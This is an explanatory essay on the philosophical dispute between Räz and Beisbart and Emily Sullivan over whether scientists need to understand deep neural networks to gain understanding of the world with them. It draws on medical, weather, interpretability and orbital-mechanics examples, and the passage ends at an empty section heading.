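# Räz and Beisbart on why understanding deep learning matters for science

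## Sullivan's claim and the question in dispute

Scientists use deep neural networks to forecast the weather, sort photographs of skin lesions and predict disease, although nobody fully understands how these models arrive at their results. In *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning*, Räz and Beisbart (2022) argue that scientists can understand the world with a model they do not understand, but only in a weak sense. Researchers may use a network to find patterns and form hypotheses, but without knowing why it predicts well, they cannot use it to explain what they study. Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart wrote the paper as philosophers at the University of Bern, and it appeared in the journal *Erkenntnis*, online on 7 August 2022 and in print in 2024.

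Räz and Beisbart were replying to Emily Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2019). Philosophers of science have commonly held that simple models give more understanding than complicated ones, partly because scientists seem to need to understand how a model works before they can learn about the world from it. Sullivan, then at Delft University of Technology, disagreed. In her view, what limits scientists' understanding is a lack of evidence connecting the neural network with its target phenomenon, the part of the world they use it to study.

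### Training, testing and opacity

A deep neural network turns one list of numbers into another by way of many layers of simple units. For a photograph, the input is a list of pixel values, and the output may be a score for each possible label. Each unit takes the numbers x₁ to xₙ from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function σ. Its own output is therefore

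σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where b is one more adjustable number. The designers choose σ, the number of layers and the number of units. They do not choose the weights, of which a large network may have hundreds of millions.

Training sets the network's weights, which start at random values. The training program feeds in an example that people have labelled with the correct answer and compares the network's output with the label. It then works backwards through the layers to compute how much each weight contributed to the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After very many rounds, the network makes few mistakes on its training examples. It might have memorized them, so modellers also count its mistakes on data that played no part in training. Computer scientists call success on these data generalization. This test is limited because the held-back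 data usually come from the same source as the training data, so a quirk of that source will help the network on both.

Anyone who has the file can read every weight, but reading them does not help much, and this is what people mean when they call networks opaque. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, describe a narrow sense of the word, which goes back to the philosopher Paul Humphreys, in which a computation is opaque if it has too many steps for a person to follow in reasonable time. Networks are also opaque in the broader sense of being hard to understand, because researchers cannot easily match the activity of the units to features that they recognize in the data. Joel Dudley, who helped to build one of Sullivan's examples, said, "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work".

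### What there is to understand

Suppose a network labels photographs of moles as harmless or cancerous. A computer scientist may want to understand the model and how it behaves in general. A patient may want to understand a single prediction, such as why the network labelled one particular photograph cancerous. A dermatologist may hope to use the network as a tool for understanding skin cancer.

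Räz and Beisbart explicitly contrast understanding *of* a network with understanding *with* a network, as Sullivan had in different words. The patient's question, which has no separate place in that contrast, enters their paper through a distinction from computer science between local explanations, which concern a single input, and global ones, which concern a model's behaviour over many inputs. Whether a network itself understands anything is a separate question. Freeborn (2026) argues in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that many networks do, though their understanding generally falls short of the scientific ideal.

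The word "understanding" also has more than one sense. Explanatory understanding is understanding why something is the case. For example, a driver has it if she knows that her car will not start because the headlights drained the battery overnight, and can work out that it would have started if she had switched them off. Räz and Beisbart do not adopt a particular account of explanatory understanding, but they insist that it requires coming close to a correct explanation.

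Objectual understanding means grasping a subject area through the connections within it. A commuter who knows where bus lines meet and which ones run late in the rain understands the city's buses in this sense, even if she has no idea why the number 12 always has the worst delays. In his 2025 follow-up, *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart points out that such connections can be merely statistical or logical. Some objectual understanding is therefore possible without any explanation.

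Explanations also differ in how much they commit us to. A how-possibly explanation describes what could have produced something, while a how-actually explanation describes what did produce it. If there is water on the kitchen floor, "The dishwasher may have leaked" is a how-possibly explanation. "The dog knocked over its bowl", from someone who saw it happen, is a how-actually explanation.

Much of the dispute depends on these distinctions. Sullivan declines to define understanding but offers the slogan "explaining why helps us to understand why", from which Räz and Beisbart infer that explanatory understanding is her main concern. If she meant only the commuter's kind of understanding, they would have much less to object to.

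### Three networks

Sullivan compares three networks that she takes to be equally opaque, and asks what scientists can learn from each.

In *Deep Patient*, Miotto, Li and colleagues (2016) trained a three-layer network to restore randomly blanked-out parts of the electronic records of about 700,000 patients at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. Their aim was to obtain from the trained network a summary of each patient in 500 numbers. A separate method, which combines the outputs of a hundred decision trees for each disease, turned these summaries into probabilities for 78 conditions. The team tested the system on 76,214 other patients, using their records up to the end of 2013 to predict new diagnoses in 2014. Averaged over the conditions, the system gave a patient who later received the diagnosis a higher probability than one who did not about 77 per cent of the time. Using the raw records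 instead of the summaries gave 66 per cent, and random guessing would give 50.

For schizophrenia, which doctors find hard to predict, the figure was 85 per cent. For diabetes without complications, it was below 60. Miotto and colleagues put this down partly to their data. They had recorded how often a patient had a laboratory test but not the results, and since doctors order the tests for diabetes at routine check-ups, the number of tests hardly separates the sick from the healthy. Sullivan concludes that the model partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests rather than the development of disease. She thinks it yields hypotheses worth testing and how-possibly explanations (Räz and Beisbart dispute the latter), but does not yet explain why people fall ill. The researchers traced the fault through what they knew about clinics and records, without having to look inside the network, which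 fits her case.

Her second example is a classifier for skin cancer. Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017), in *Dermatologist–level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, trained a network to recognize melanoma and other lesions in photographs. Sullivan reports the researchers' claim that it outperformed dermatologists. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* lists their performance as comparable. The network was correct 72 per cent of the time and the doctors 66 per cent when they sorted lesions into broad classes, and 55 and 54 per cent when they used nine finer ones. Whether the network outperformed dermatologists or matched them matters little to her argument, which relies on the fact that doctors already judged moles by eye and that a large body of research connected a mole's appearance with the chance of cancer. Given this,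 she argues, the network can help physicians understand why a certain mole should be biopsied, and it may draw their attention to visual signs that nobody had noticed. The training photographs showed mostly white skin, which Sullivan thinks limits the understanding to part of the population but does not eliminate it.

A model that predicts sexual orientation from faces is at the other extreme. In *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation*, Wang and Kosinski (2018) used photographs of white Americans from a dating website where users stated their orientation. Given five photographs each of a gay person and a straight person of the same sex, the model told them apart in 91 per cent of cases for men and 83 per cent for women. Wang and Kosinski offered the result as support for a theory that traces same-sex orientation to hormone levels before birth,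 which would also affect the face.

Sullivan rejects that step. Many of the features the model uses come from grooming and from how people pose for a dating profile, as its makers acknowledged, and these have nothing to do with hormones in the womb. *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, a critique of the study, mentions eyeshadow as one visible difference between the averaged faces. Sullivan adds that much of the independent evidence counts against the hormone theory or against a link between facial structure and orientation. Kosinski and Wang report in *Author Note* that two other teams have replicated the study on their own data. This makes the prediction more secure but gives the theory little support, because the same grooming habits can recur across collections of photographs.

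Sullivan argues that opacity cannot explain why the three models differ in how much understanding they provide, since all three are equally opaque. Doctors gain a good deal of understanding from the melanoma classifier and less from Deep Patient, while the face model doesn't help anyone understand why people have the sexual orientation they have. Understanding varies with the evidence that links each network to its target phenomenon. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty". Scientists reduce it through work outside the model. For Deep Patient, she suggests clinical trials, studies that follow patients over years, and further statistical models to check the results. How much evidence is enough depends on the standards of the field.

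Sullivan's premise that the three models are equally opaque is weakly supported. She gives no measure of opacity and relies on the models' broad similarity, although Deep Patient combines a network with a forest of decision trees and the melanoma classifier has a quite different design. Her argument could probably allow some differences in opacity, as long as they don't correlate with differences in understanding. Beisbart's more serious objection concerns link uncertainty itself. Strong evidence that a network tracks correlations in its target would seem to make the link secure, but would leave open whether the network contains anything that explains those correlations.

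### The two theses

Räz and Beisbart split Sullivan's position into what they call the Positive Thesis and the Negative Thesis. The Positive Thesis is that understanding phenomena with machine learning models requires models that are suitably linked to those phenomena. The Negative Thesis is that it does not require a better understanding of how the models work than we currently have.

The last few words of the Negative Thesis matter because Sullivan grants that scientists could explain very little with a model if they knew only which outputs went with which inputs. She claims that they already know enough from the way they train and test networks and from techniques for checking what a network responds to. Räz and Beisbart do not ask for perfect understanding of the target, since a better grasp of the model would trivially help with that. Sullivan has since moved some way towards her critics.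 In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, she demands more transparency the greater the harm that a mistaken conclusion could do.

Räz and Beisbart do not dispute the Positive Thesis. Their first objection to Sullivan is logical. Evidence that the link matters is not evidence that understanding the model doesn't matter. If three plants are kept in the same dim room, one watered daily, one weekly and one never, the differences in growth will show that water matters, but not that light doesn't, because the light never varied. All three plants might have grown better by a window. Sullivan's comparison likewise holds opacity fixed, so it cannot show what effect less opacity would have.

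The melanoma classifier supports Sullivan's claim better on its own than as part of a comparison. If doctors really understand skin cancer better through a network that they barely understand, that single case shows that opacity does not always prevent understanding. But the argument then depends on whether the doctors have learned why a lesion is cancerous or have only gained a more reliable way to spot cancerous lesions.

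The dispute is also narrower than the titles of the two papers suggest. Sullivan mostly has simple networks in mind, and Räz and Beisbart follow her. They discuss feedforward networks, in which signals run in one direction from input to output, with every unit connected to all units of the next layer, and they assume training on labelled data. Sullivan's leading example, Deep Patient, does not quite fit, because its network learned without labels. Neither paper deals with large language models.

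The three networks alone cannot establish the Negative Thesis, so Sullivan needs a separate argument for it. She argues from cases where scientists safely ignore a program's inner workings, such as a subroutine that computes factorials or a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated. She holds that a neural network is like these programs in the relevant respects.

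## The digit classifier: what is known about a network and its predictions

A climate modeller whose program needs factorials does not have to know how the program computes them. The factorial of 5, written 5!, is 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 120. A loop starts at 1 and multiplies by 2, 3, 4 and 5 in turn. A recursive procedure replaces 5! with 5 × 4!, then 4! with 4 × 3!, and so on down to 1, and then multiplies everything together. Both return 120, and the choice between them makes no difference to what the modeller learns about the climate. Sullivan calls the hidden part of such a program an implementation black box and thinks such boxes are usually harmless.

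Sullivan's other example is Thomas Schelling's model of how neighbourhoods become segregated. Agents of two types occupy the squares of a grid. If fewer than 30 per cent of an agent's neighbours are of its own type, it moves to the nearest free square, so an agent with eight neighbours stays only if at least three are of its type. The process runs until no agent moves. The grid ends up segregated, although every agent would have stayed as part of a local minority. Schelling used coins on a checkerboard, and later researchers have used computers. Sullivan points out that people can learn from the model how mild preferences could segregate a town without knowing which was used or following any particular coin.

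She grants, though, that inputs and outputs alone explain very little. A box that computes factorials is of little use to someone who has never heard of factorials, but it is harmless for the climate modeller, who already knows what it computes. Räz and Beisbart deny that anyone knows what a neural network computes.

### The true classifier and the learned one

Räz and Beisbart's example is a network that classifies handwritten digits. It learns from MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 by 28 pixels and labelled with the correct digit. The real images contain shades of grey, but they simplify by making every pixel black or white. Some networks classify more than 99 per cent of the test images correctly.

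"The function the network computes" could mean either of two functions. The true classifier, f, assigns to each possible image the digit that a competent reader would see in it. The learned function, f̂ ("f-hat"), assigns to each image whatever the trained network outputs. These are different functions, although they agree on nearly all the test images and training is meant to bring them close together.

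People know f only through examples. An image has 784 pixels, so there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible black-and-white images, or about 10²³⁶, of which MNIST labels 70,000. Most of the others show no digit, but those that do are still far too many to label by hand. A short rule can specify a function even when it has too many inputs to list. The factorial function has infinitely many inputs, and "multiply the whole numbers from 1 to n" gives the factorial of every one. Nobody has a rule like that for digits. The description "the digit that a competent reader would see" is just as short, but applying it requires a person to look at each image.

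The problem with f̂ is different, because a complete procedure for computing it exists. The weights and the formula for a single unit determine the output for every image, and a computer can calculate it in an instant. But the procedure is too long for people to reason with, and sometimes even researchers cannot predict how a slight change to an image will affect the output. Knowing that f̂ is close to f doesn't help, because nobody can write down f. Räz and Beisbart conclude that networks lack "functional transparency", the philosopher Kathleen Creel's term for knowing which algorithm a system carries out.

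Sullivan could answer that nobody can predict the moves on Schelling's board either. But Schelling chose his rule in advance, and it expresses a simple idea, that people leave when their group is clearly outnumbered. Scientists can think through what would happen if the threshold were 50 per cent instead of 30. A network acquires its rule in training, and nobody can state it. The designers did choose the training procedure, gradient descent, which explains where the weights came from but is the same whether the network learns digits or diseases. Sullivan herself says that pointing to it does not give "the right sort of insight" into why certain medical indicators go with a disease.

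The analogy with factorials therefore fails. The Negative Thesis could still be true if modellers know enough about f̂ without knowing it in full, which is Sullivan's fallback position. When modellers train and test a network, they rely on the statistical assumption that a model that fits enough examples will also fit new ones. They also take precautions such as dropout, which randomly switches off units or connections during training to make the network less likely to pick up quirks of the data. The value of this knowledge depends partly on whether anyone understands why networks generalize. Modellers can also examine the finished network indirectly. Sullivan mentions a classifier that distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. An indirect test can reveal this, and the modellers can then reject the network.

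### What a saliency map shows

Sullivan singles out one indirect test, the saliency map, a picture that highlights the pixels that mattered most to a classification. Räz and Beisbart define it as the gradient of the network's output with respect to the input. The gradient contains one number for each pixel, which is the rate at which the output changes when only that pixel gets slightly brighter.

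Suppose an image has only two pixels, with brightness x₁ and x₂, and a tiny network computes max(0, x₁ − x₂). At (0.51, 0.50) the output is 0.01. Brightening the first pixel a little raises the output by the same amount, and brightening the second lowers it by the same amount, so the gradient is (1, −1). At (0.50, 0.51) the difference is negative, so the output is 0 and stays there under any very small change, which makes the gradient (0, 0). The two images look identical, but on a map of the gradients both pixels matter in the first image and neither matters in the second. The second map is also a poor guide to larger changes, because raising x₁ from 0.50 to 0.55 increases the output to 0.04.

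The graph of this function is two flat surfaces that meet at a crease. A large network of similar units has an enormous number of such surfaces, and a saliency map describes only the one on which the image lies. The map is therefore a local explanation, whereas knowing f̂ would require a global one. Researchers could try to build a global explanation by generalizing from the maps of many images. Räz and Beisbart doubt that this is feasible, because maps can differ sharply even between similar images, so the sample might have to be huge. Each map would also have to be reliable.

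### Are the maps reliable?

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised two tests of whether a saliency map reflects what a network has learned. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and compared the maps from before and after. If a map reflects what the network has learned, it should change. They randomized the layers in stages, from the output layer back to the input, with 17 stages for Inception v3, a large classifier of photographs. In a variant, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others as trained.

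For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it fitted more than 95 per cent of them. This network had memorized its examples and could only guess on new images. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. They explain the reasoning with medical scans. If someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random and the explanations stayed the same, those explanations never explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

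Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which computes gradients at a late layer of the network instead of at the pixels. Guided BackProp, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed, and so did its combination with GradCAM. In the first test, the maps from these two methods changed little however many layers the researchers randomized.

Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. This method adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies the total by the difference between the two images. After several stages of randomization, its map still showed the outline of a bird, although positive and negative values no longer matched those of the original. The outline came from the multiplication, which carries the shapes in the photograph into the map. Adebayo and colleagues got very similar pictures from an edge detector,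 a simple program that finds outlines without a trained model. Someone who expects the network to recognize birds by their shape could easily take such a map as confirmation.

Räz and Beisbart cite these tests as a reason to doubt saliency maps even for single predictions. The tests support that doubt less than they suggest, since they define saliency maps as plain gradients, and plain gradients passed. But passing shows only that a map depends on the weights, and a bad explanation might depend on them too. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), a study of a newer type of image classifier, overlooks this. It reports that its maps changed greatly after randomization and infers that they highlight what the model really uses. The outcome can also depend on how researchers randomize the weights, according to *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*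 (2021). In its image experiments, every method that left the gradients unmodified responded to the randomization.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) raises a more serious problem for methods that score how much each feature of an input contributes to the output. Two of the most popular, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, are "complete", which means the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a baseline, such as a black image or the average over the training data. They are also "linear", so if a model just adds up separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the score it would get on its own. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for any method with these two properties, and any reasonably flexible class of models, someone who sees only the scores cannot be sure of doing better than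 random guessing when predicting how the output would respond to a change in a feature.

An image with a single pixel shows how this can happen. Let the baseline be x = 0 and the image x = 1. Since there is only one score, completeness requires it to equal f(1) − f(0). Suppose one model computes |x − 0.5|, which is rising at x = 1, a second computes −|x − 0.5|, which is falling there, and a third always outputs 0.5. All three get a score of 0, so a user who takes this to mean that the pixel doesn't matter will be wrong about the first two. The general proof works in a similar way, by changing what a model does far from the image until the score comes out as desired. Plain gradients don't depend on the baseline, and Bilodeau and colleagues proved that they are reliable for sufficiently small changes.

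The theorem is about worst cases, and the methods might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested how well the methods predicted whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance. Gradients and two other local methods could beat them on simple tabular data, but on images no method did much better than guessing. The image test was harsh because each feature was a single pixel, whereas a dermatologist would ask about a whole patch of a mole. Scoring groups of features may be more promising. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contains a proof that scoring features one by one fails even for some very simple functions with correlated features, and a positive result for scoring them in groups.

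Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times with the feature altered. To find out whether the wolf classifier relies on snow, one could replace the snow with grass in a few hundred photographs and count how often the label changes. This helps Sullivan's case because it doesn't require looking inside the network, though someone has to suspect the snow first. Sullivan had already conceded that saliency maps offer "general approximations, not detailed assessments" and leave many of a network's dependencies hidden. Räz and Beisbart grant that the maps can expose a bad proxy. The two sides largely agree on what the maps can do, but disagree about whether that is enough to explain anything with the network.

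### Reading single neurons

Räz and Beisbart wrote in 2022 that networks "largely remain black boxes". Mechanistic interpretability researchers, who try to describe a network's computations in terms people can follow, have since given reasons to qualify this claim.

For years, researchers had trouble interpreting individual units, or neurons, because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image classifier, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that a network with too few neurons for all its concepts spreads each concept over several of them. Researchers therefore looked for other building blocks, which they call features, and Anthropic (2025) described how these interact in circuits to produce a language model's output. According to the company's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, understanding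 the circuits took a few hours of human effort even for prompts of only tens of words. Such an explanation reveals far more than a saliency map, but it is still local.

In 2026 several teams returned to studying neurons directly. Arora, Wu and colleagues showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers can trace circuits directly on a language model's neurons. In October, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its classic examples, some of which Cammarata had helped to find. Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately and estimated that about 90 per cent of these halves in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. By this estimate, another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and only 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained.

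In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates a neuron in a language model and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron was active for two apparently unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it pushed the model towards the word "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the evangelist. Shone and Dunlap, who did the work at Anthropic, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) wrote short descriptions of neurons in another language model and tested whether a second model could use them to predict if a neuron would respond to a passage.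 The second model was right 95 per cent of the time, although the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier. Some neurons had several unrelated functions.

Nearly all these findings concern language models, which Sullivan and her critics leave aside. Cammarata's essay also covers image classifiers, which are much closer to the digit example. Researchers had understood almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early classifier of photographs. Cammarata changed the architecture but not the size or the training data, and could then easily interpret 99 to 100 per cent of them. It was the first non-trivial network that Cammarata felt was mostly understood. If others confirm this, people can now reason about what at least some image classifiers compute.

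Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and admits that the percentages depend on what one counts as a single job. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' workings. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its old aim of fully understanding how networks work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) attributes this change mainly to the urgency of safety work rather than to the aim being hopeless.

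Even if Cammarata is right about the neurons, f̂ is still nothing like the factorial. A person can know every word in a ten-thousand-page contract without knowing what it commits them to. The number of neurons to understand also grows with the model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 language models need for each word or piece of a word to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Within each family of models that used all their neurons, larger models needed a smaller share, but the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

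Functional transparency is therefore best seen as a matter of degree, and networks can have more of it than Räz and Beisbart supposed. This doesn't automatically count against Sullivan. One could test her Negative Thesis by giving scientists a more readable version of a network they already use, without changing the evidence that links it to the world. If they could explain more about the disease or the weather than before, she would be wrong.

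## Patients, weather and planets: when a prediction explains something

Suppose Deep Patient gives a man a high probability of schizophrenia, and a few months later his doctors diagnose it. The prediction was correct, but nobody has learned why he fell ill. Sullivan accepts this but still thinks researchers gain some understanding from the model. Räz and Beisbart find three achievements in her cases that might amount to understanding: the models predict accurately, provide how-possibly explanations, and give researchers ideas for further work.

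Räz and Beisbart consider accurate prediction necessary for explanation, because a model that gets the facts wrong can hardly account for them. But accurate prediction isn't enough. Sailors used tide tables for centuries before Newton traced the tides to the pull of the Moon and the Sun, and those tables often worked well without explaining the tides.

How-possibly explanations come closer. Räz and Beisbart mention computer simulations of the Anasazi, who lived in what is now the southwestern United States. The simulated agents reproduce facts about the community's history, but if the real inhabitants behaved differently, the simulation matches the history without explaining it. Philosophers disagree about whether a how-possibly explanation is ever enough for explanatory understanding. Räz and Beisbart need only claim that it provides less understanding than a how-actually explanation.

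Räz and Beisbart also doubt that Deep Patient provides a how-possibly explanation of disease. Sullivan thinks it answers the question of how anyone could forecast so many different illnesses. That question is about prediction, and the answer is that hospital records contain enough clues. A how-possibly explanation of schizophrenia would have to name something that could cause it, such as an infection before birth. Researchers might find candidates by checking which entries in a patient's record raised the predicted probability, as Beisbart recommends. But they would then be learning how the model works, which Sullivan thought was unnecessary.

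Ideas for further work are the easiest of the three to get, since even an inaccurate model can supply them. The chemist August Kekulé said that a daydream about a snake biting its own tail gave him the idea for the ring structure of benzene, but the daydream didn't explain benzene.

The meaning of the Negative Thesis therefore depends on what counts as understanding. On a weak reading, scientists can get predictions and promising ideas from networks that they understand no better than they do now. Räz and Beisbart accept this but don't find it very interesting. On the strong reading, scientists can also get something close to a how-actually explanation from these networks, which Räz and Beisbart deny.

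Räz and Beisbart find the Negative Thesis much more plausible for objectual understanding. Sorting animals into species helps people understand the animal world even where it doesn't explain anything, and a network that shows which illnesses tend to occur together could do the same for medicine. They are perhaps too quick to call this weak reading uninteresting, because much of medicine consists of knowing what tends to occur together. Still, they are right that it claims less than Sullivan's slogan, which is about explaining why.

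### A weather forecast and five conditions

Deep Patient is easy to criticize because doctors know little about the causes of many of the diseases it predicts. The weather is a harder case because its physics is well understood and networks forecast it well. Beisbart opens his 2025 sequel with an example from *Sub-seasonal forecasting with a large ensemble of deep-learning weather prediction models* (Weyn, Durran and colleagues, 2021).

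Weyn and colleagues trained 32 slightly different networks on past weather. Each network takes in the state of the atmosphere at two moments six hours apart and predicts the state six and twelve hours later. The program feeds each output back in as the next input until the forecast reaches six weeks. The networks track six quantities around the globe, including the temperature near the ground and the amount of water vapour in the air. They also receive the incoming sunlight, the height of the terrain and a map of land and sea, but no equations of physics.

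Running each network from ten slightly different estimates of the current weather produced 320 forecasts in three minutes on a single graphics processor. Over land, the forecasts for four weeks ahead and for five to six weeks ahead were only modestly worse than those of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, whose physics-based system needs one of the world's most powerful computers. Nobody forecasts well that far ahead, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. At shorter range, the European Centre did better.

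Suppose the networks correctly predict a hot week in Spain. Beisbart asks whether a scientist who knows only how to train and run them now understands why the week was hot. He sets five conditions for understanding, drawn from several theories so that his argument doesn't depend on any one of them. The scientist must have an explanation, it must be correct or at least fit the central data, and she must accept it, be able to reason with it, and be justified in accepting it.

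Beisbart treats an explanation as an argument whose conclusion is what happened. The argument must include something like a law of nature, a cause or a mechanism, or else follow a pattern of reasoning that also accounts for many other phenomena. One can write the network's forecast as an argument too. The atmosphere was in a certain state on Monday, it changes in the way that the network's function describes, and therefore Spain will be hot. The function may conceal a law or a mechanism, but its success doesn't show whether it does. By contrast, programmers build a physics-based forecast on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move and apply equally to water in a pipe, so they know that it contains an explanation.

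The network's argument may also contain too much, since a good explanation leaves out what is irrelevant. Its output is a long list of numbers covering the whole globe, most of which have nothing to do with Spain.

Without an explanation, the scientist can meet the other conditions only in a weaker form. For correctness, a good record of forecasts is evidence that the function maps today's weather to next week's, but it doesn't show that the network contains a correct explanation. For acceptance, she can believe that the network contains the right explanation without knowing what it is. Beisbart compares this to trusting that Berta knows where the party is when you don't know yourself.

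She can also reason about the weather up to a point. She might run the network again with drier air over Africa and see whether Spain still gets hot, or use it so often that she develops a feel for what it will predict. Beisbart thinks this feel gives her some objectual understanding. If she has to run the network every time, he says, the understanding belongs at most to her and the computer together. She doesn't reason from an explanation in either case.

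Her justification is a little better. She knows that the network uses temperature and other quantities that affect later weather, and it would be surprising if it forecast well using false explanatory information. But the network might rely only on correlations, or contain a how-possibly explanation that happens to give the right results.

### Whether better forecasts would help

Forecasting networks have improved quickly since 2021, and Beisbart cites later ones that outperform traditional computer models. Greater accuracy gives the scientist more reason to trust the network's function, but she still doesn't know what is in it. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, gives a general reason for caution. When a model has very many variables that only stand in for the ones that matter, many incompatible mechanisms will produce practically the same data, so predicting the data successfully is weak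 evidence for any one of them. *Simulating is not always understanding* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about large models that predict how cells behave, which is that the cause of the behaviour remains an open question however impressive the predictions are.

One result of Weyn and colleagues might suggest otherwise. When they let their model run freely for a simulated year, it spontaneously produced tropical cyclones. The model may have picked up some of the physics of cyclones, or it may equally have learned what they look like on a weather map and where they tend to appear. Better forecasts alone wouldn't settle this, because either could lead to good forecasts.

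Beisbart allows that if a network succeeded over an extremely wide range of cases, it would be hard to believe that it wasn't using the relevant laws or causes. He thinks present networks have too narrow a range for this argument, since one trained on the weather can't be expected to predict how water flows through a pipe. A network that forecast the weather perfectly would therefore persuade him less than one that also predicted flow in pipes and rivers and over aircraft wings. Even with the broader network, the scientist would know only that it contained an explanation, and would still have to find it.

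### Explanation in, explanation out

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) did find an explanation in a network. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, they trained it on the movements of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. They had 33 years of data at half-hour intervals and kept the last three for checking.

The network gives each body i an adjustable number mᵢ. For each pair of bodies, a smaller network inside it takes their two numbers and their relative position, and computes an arrow with a length and a direction. The program adds up all the arrows for a body and divides by the body's number to predict its acceleration:

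aᵢ = (Fᵢ₁ + Fᵢ₂ + …) / mᵢ.

This is Newton's second law, F = ma, solved for a, so the arrows correspond to forces and the adjustable numbers to masses. Lemos and colleagues also built in Newton's third law, that the forces between two bodies are equal and opposite, by computing one arrow for each pair and reversing it for the other body. Training then adjusted the weights and the masses together until the predicted accelerations matched the observed ones.

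At this stage they had a network that predicted orbits but was as hard to read as any other. They then used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on the small network that computed the forces. The search tried out combinations of mathematical operations and favoured formulas that were both accurate and simple. Its best result was equivalent to Newton's law of gravitation, which makes the force between two bodies proportional to

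m₁m₂ / r²,

where r is the distance between them. When Lemos and colleagues used the formula to estimate the masses again, they got almost exactly the true values.

Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out". Scientists can say that the network contains an explanation because they built it out of Newtonian mechanics. Even then, the search showed only that certain numbers in the network match the values of gravitational forces, and a person has to interpret them as forces.

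The slogan is a little unfair, because more came out than went in. Nobody gave the network the masses or the rule that gravity weakens with the square of the distance. Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that no method can discover a theory without some assumptions, and human physicists need them too. Their claim that the method can discover unknown laws is harder to assess, because they knew which law they were looking for and could recognize it. With an unknown law, they would also have had to show that the formula was the right one. As *Simulating is not always understanding* points out, such methods reduce the work of building candidate models but not of telling them apart.

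The step from network to formula is the most revealing for the dispute with Sullivan, because it comes close to testing what happens when scientists get a more readable version of a network they already have. The formula predicted the orbits more accurately than the network did. It also applies to whole galaxies, where the network would fail because they look nothing like its training data. Most importantly, a physicist can use the formula to work out what would happen if the Earth were twice as far from the Sun. The researchers obtained an explanation by finding out what part of their network computed, as Räz and Beisbart would expect.

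### Finding a cause by running a model twice

A case from climate science favours Sullivan. Benedikt Knüsel and Christoph Baumberger discuss a model trained on monthly changes in the Earth's average surface temperature and on "forcing", which is roughly the change in how much energy flows into the atmosphere. The model reproduced the observed warming when it was run with the forcing that humans cause, mainly through greenhouse gases, but not when it was run without it. The model is a random forest, which combines many decision trees, but Beisbart thinks a neural network could give similar results.

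This is John Stuart Mill's method of difference. If two situations differ in only one respect, and a phenomenon occurs in only one of them, that difference is at least part of the cause. Human-caused forcing is the only difference between the two runs, so it would seem to be part of the cause of the warming.

Beisbart points out that this works only if the model is right about how temperature depends on forcing. Changing the input must also leave all other causes as they were. Suppose a model predicts storms from barometer readings. If you set the readings high, the model will stop predicting storms, but holding a real barometer's needle in place won't stop a storm. Low air pressure affects both the barometer and the weather, and the model has no separate input for it. Researchers can rule out such a mistake only if they already know a good deal about what causes what. In the climate case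 they do, since physicists know how greenhouse gases warm the planet. From the climate model alone, they would have learned one relevant factor, but no law or mechanism.

Cosmologists have used networks in a similar way. Helen Meskhidze describes one that imitates simulations of how matter is distributed in the universe. Researchers can run it many times to learn which starting values lead to a universe like ours. They have reason to trust it because its training data came from simulations that already contain the physics.

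Beisbart concedes that researchers can use this method without knowing in detail how the model works. Identifying a cause is part of explaining something, and here the scientists identify one by combining an opaque model with knowledge about the world, much as Sullivan recommends. Räz and Beisbart can rightly reply that one cause is far from a full explanation, but doctors would still welcome the discovery of a single cause of schizophrenia.

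### Toy models and missing mechanisms

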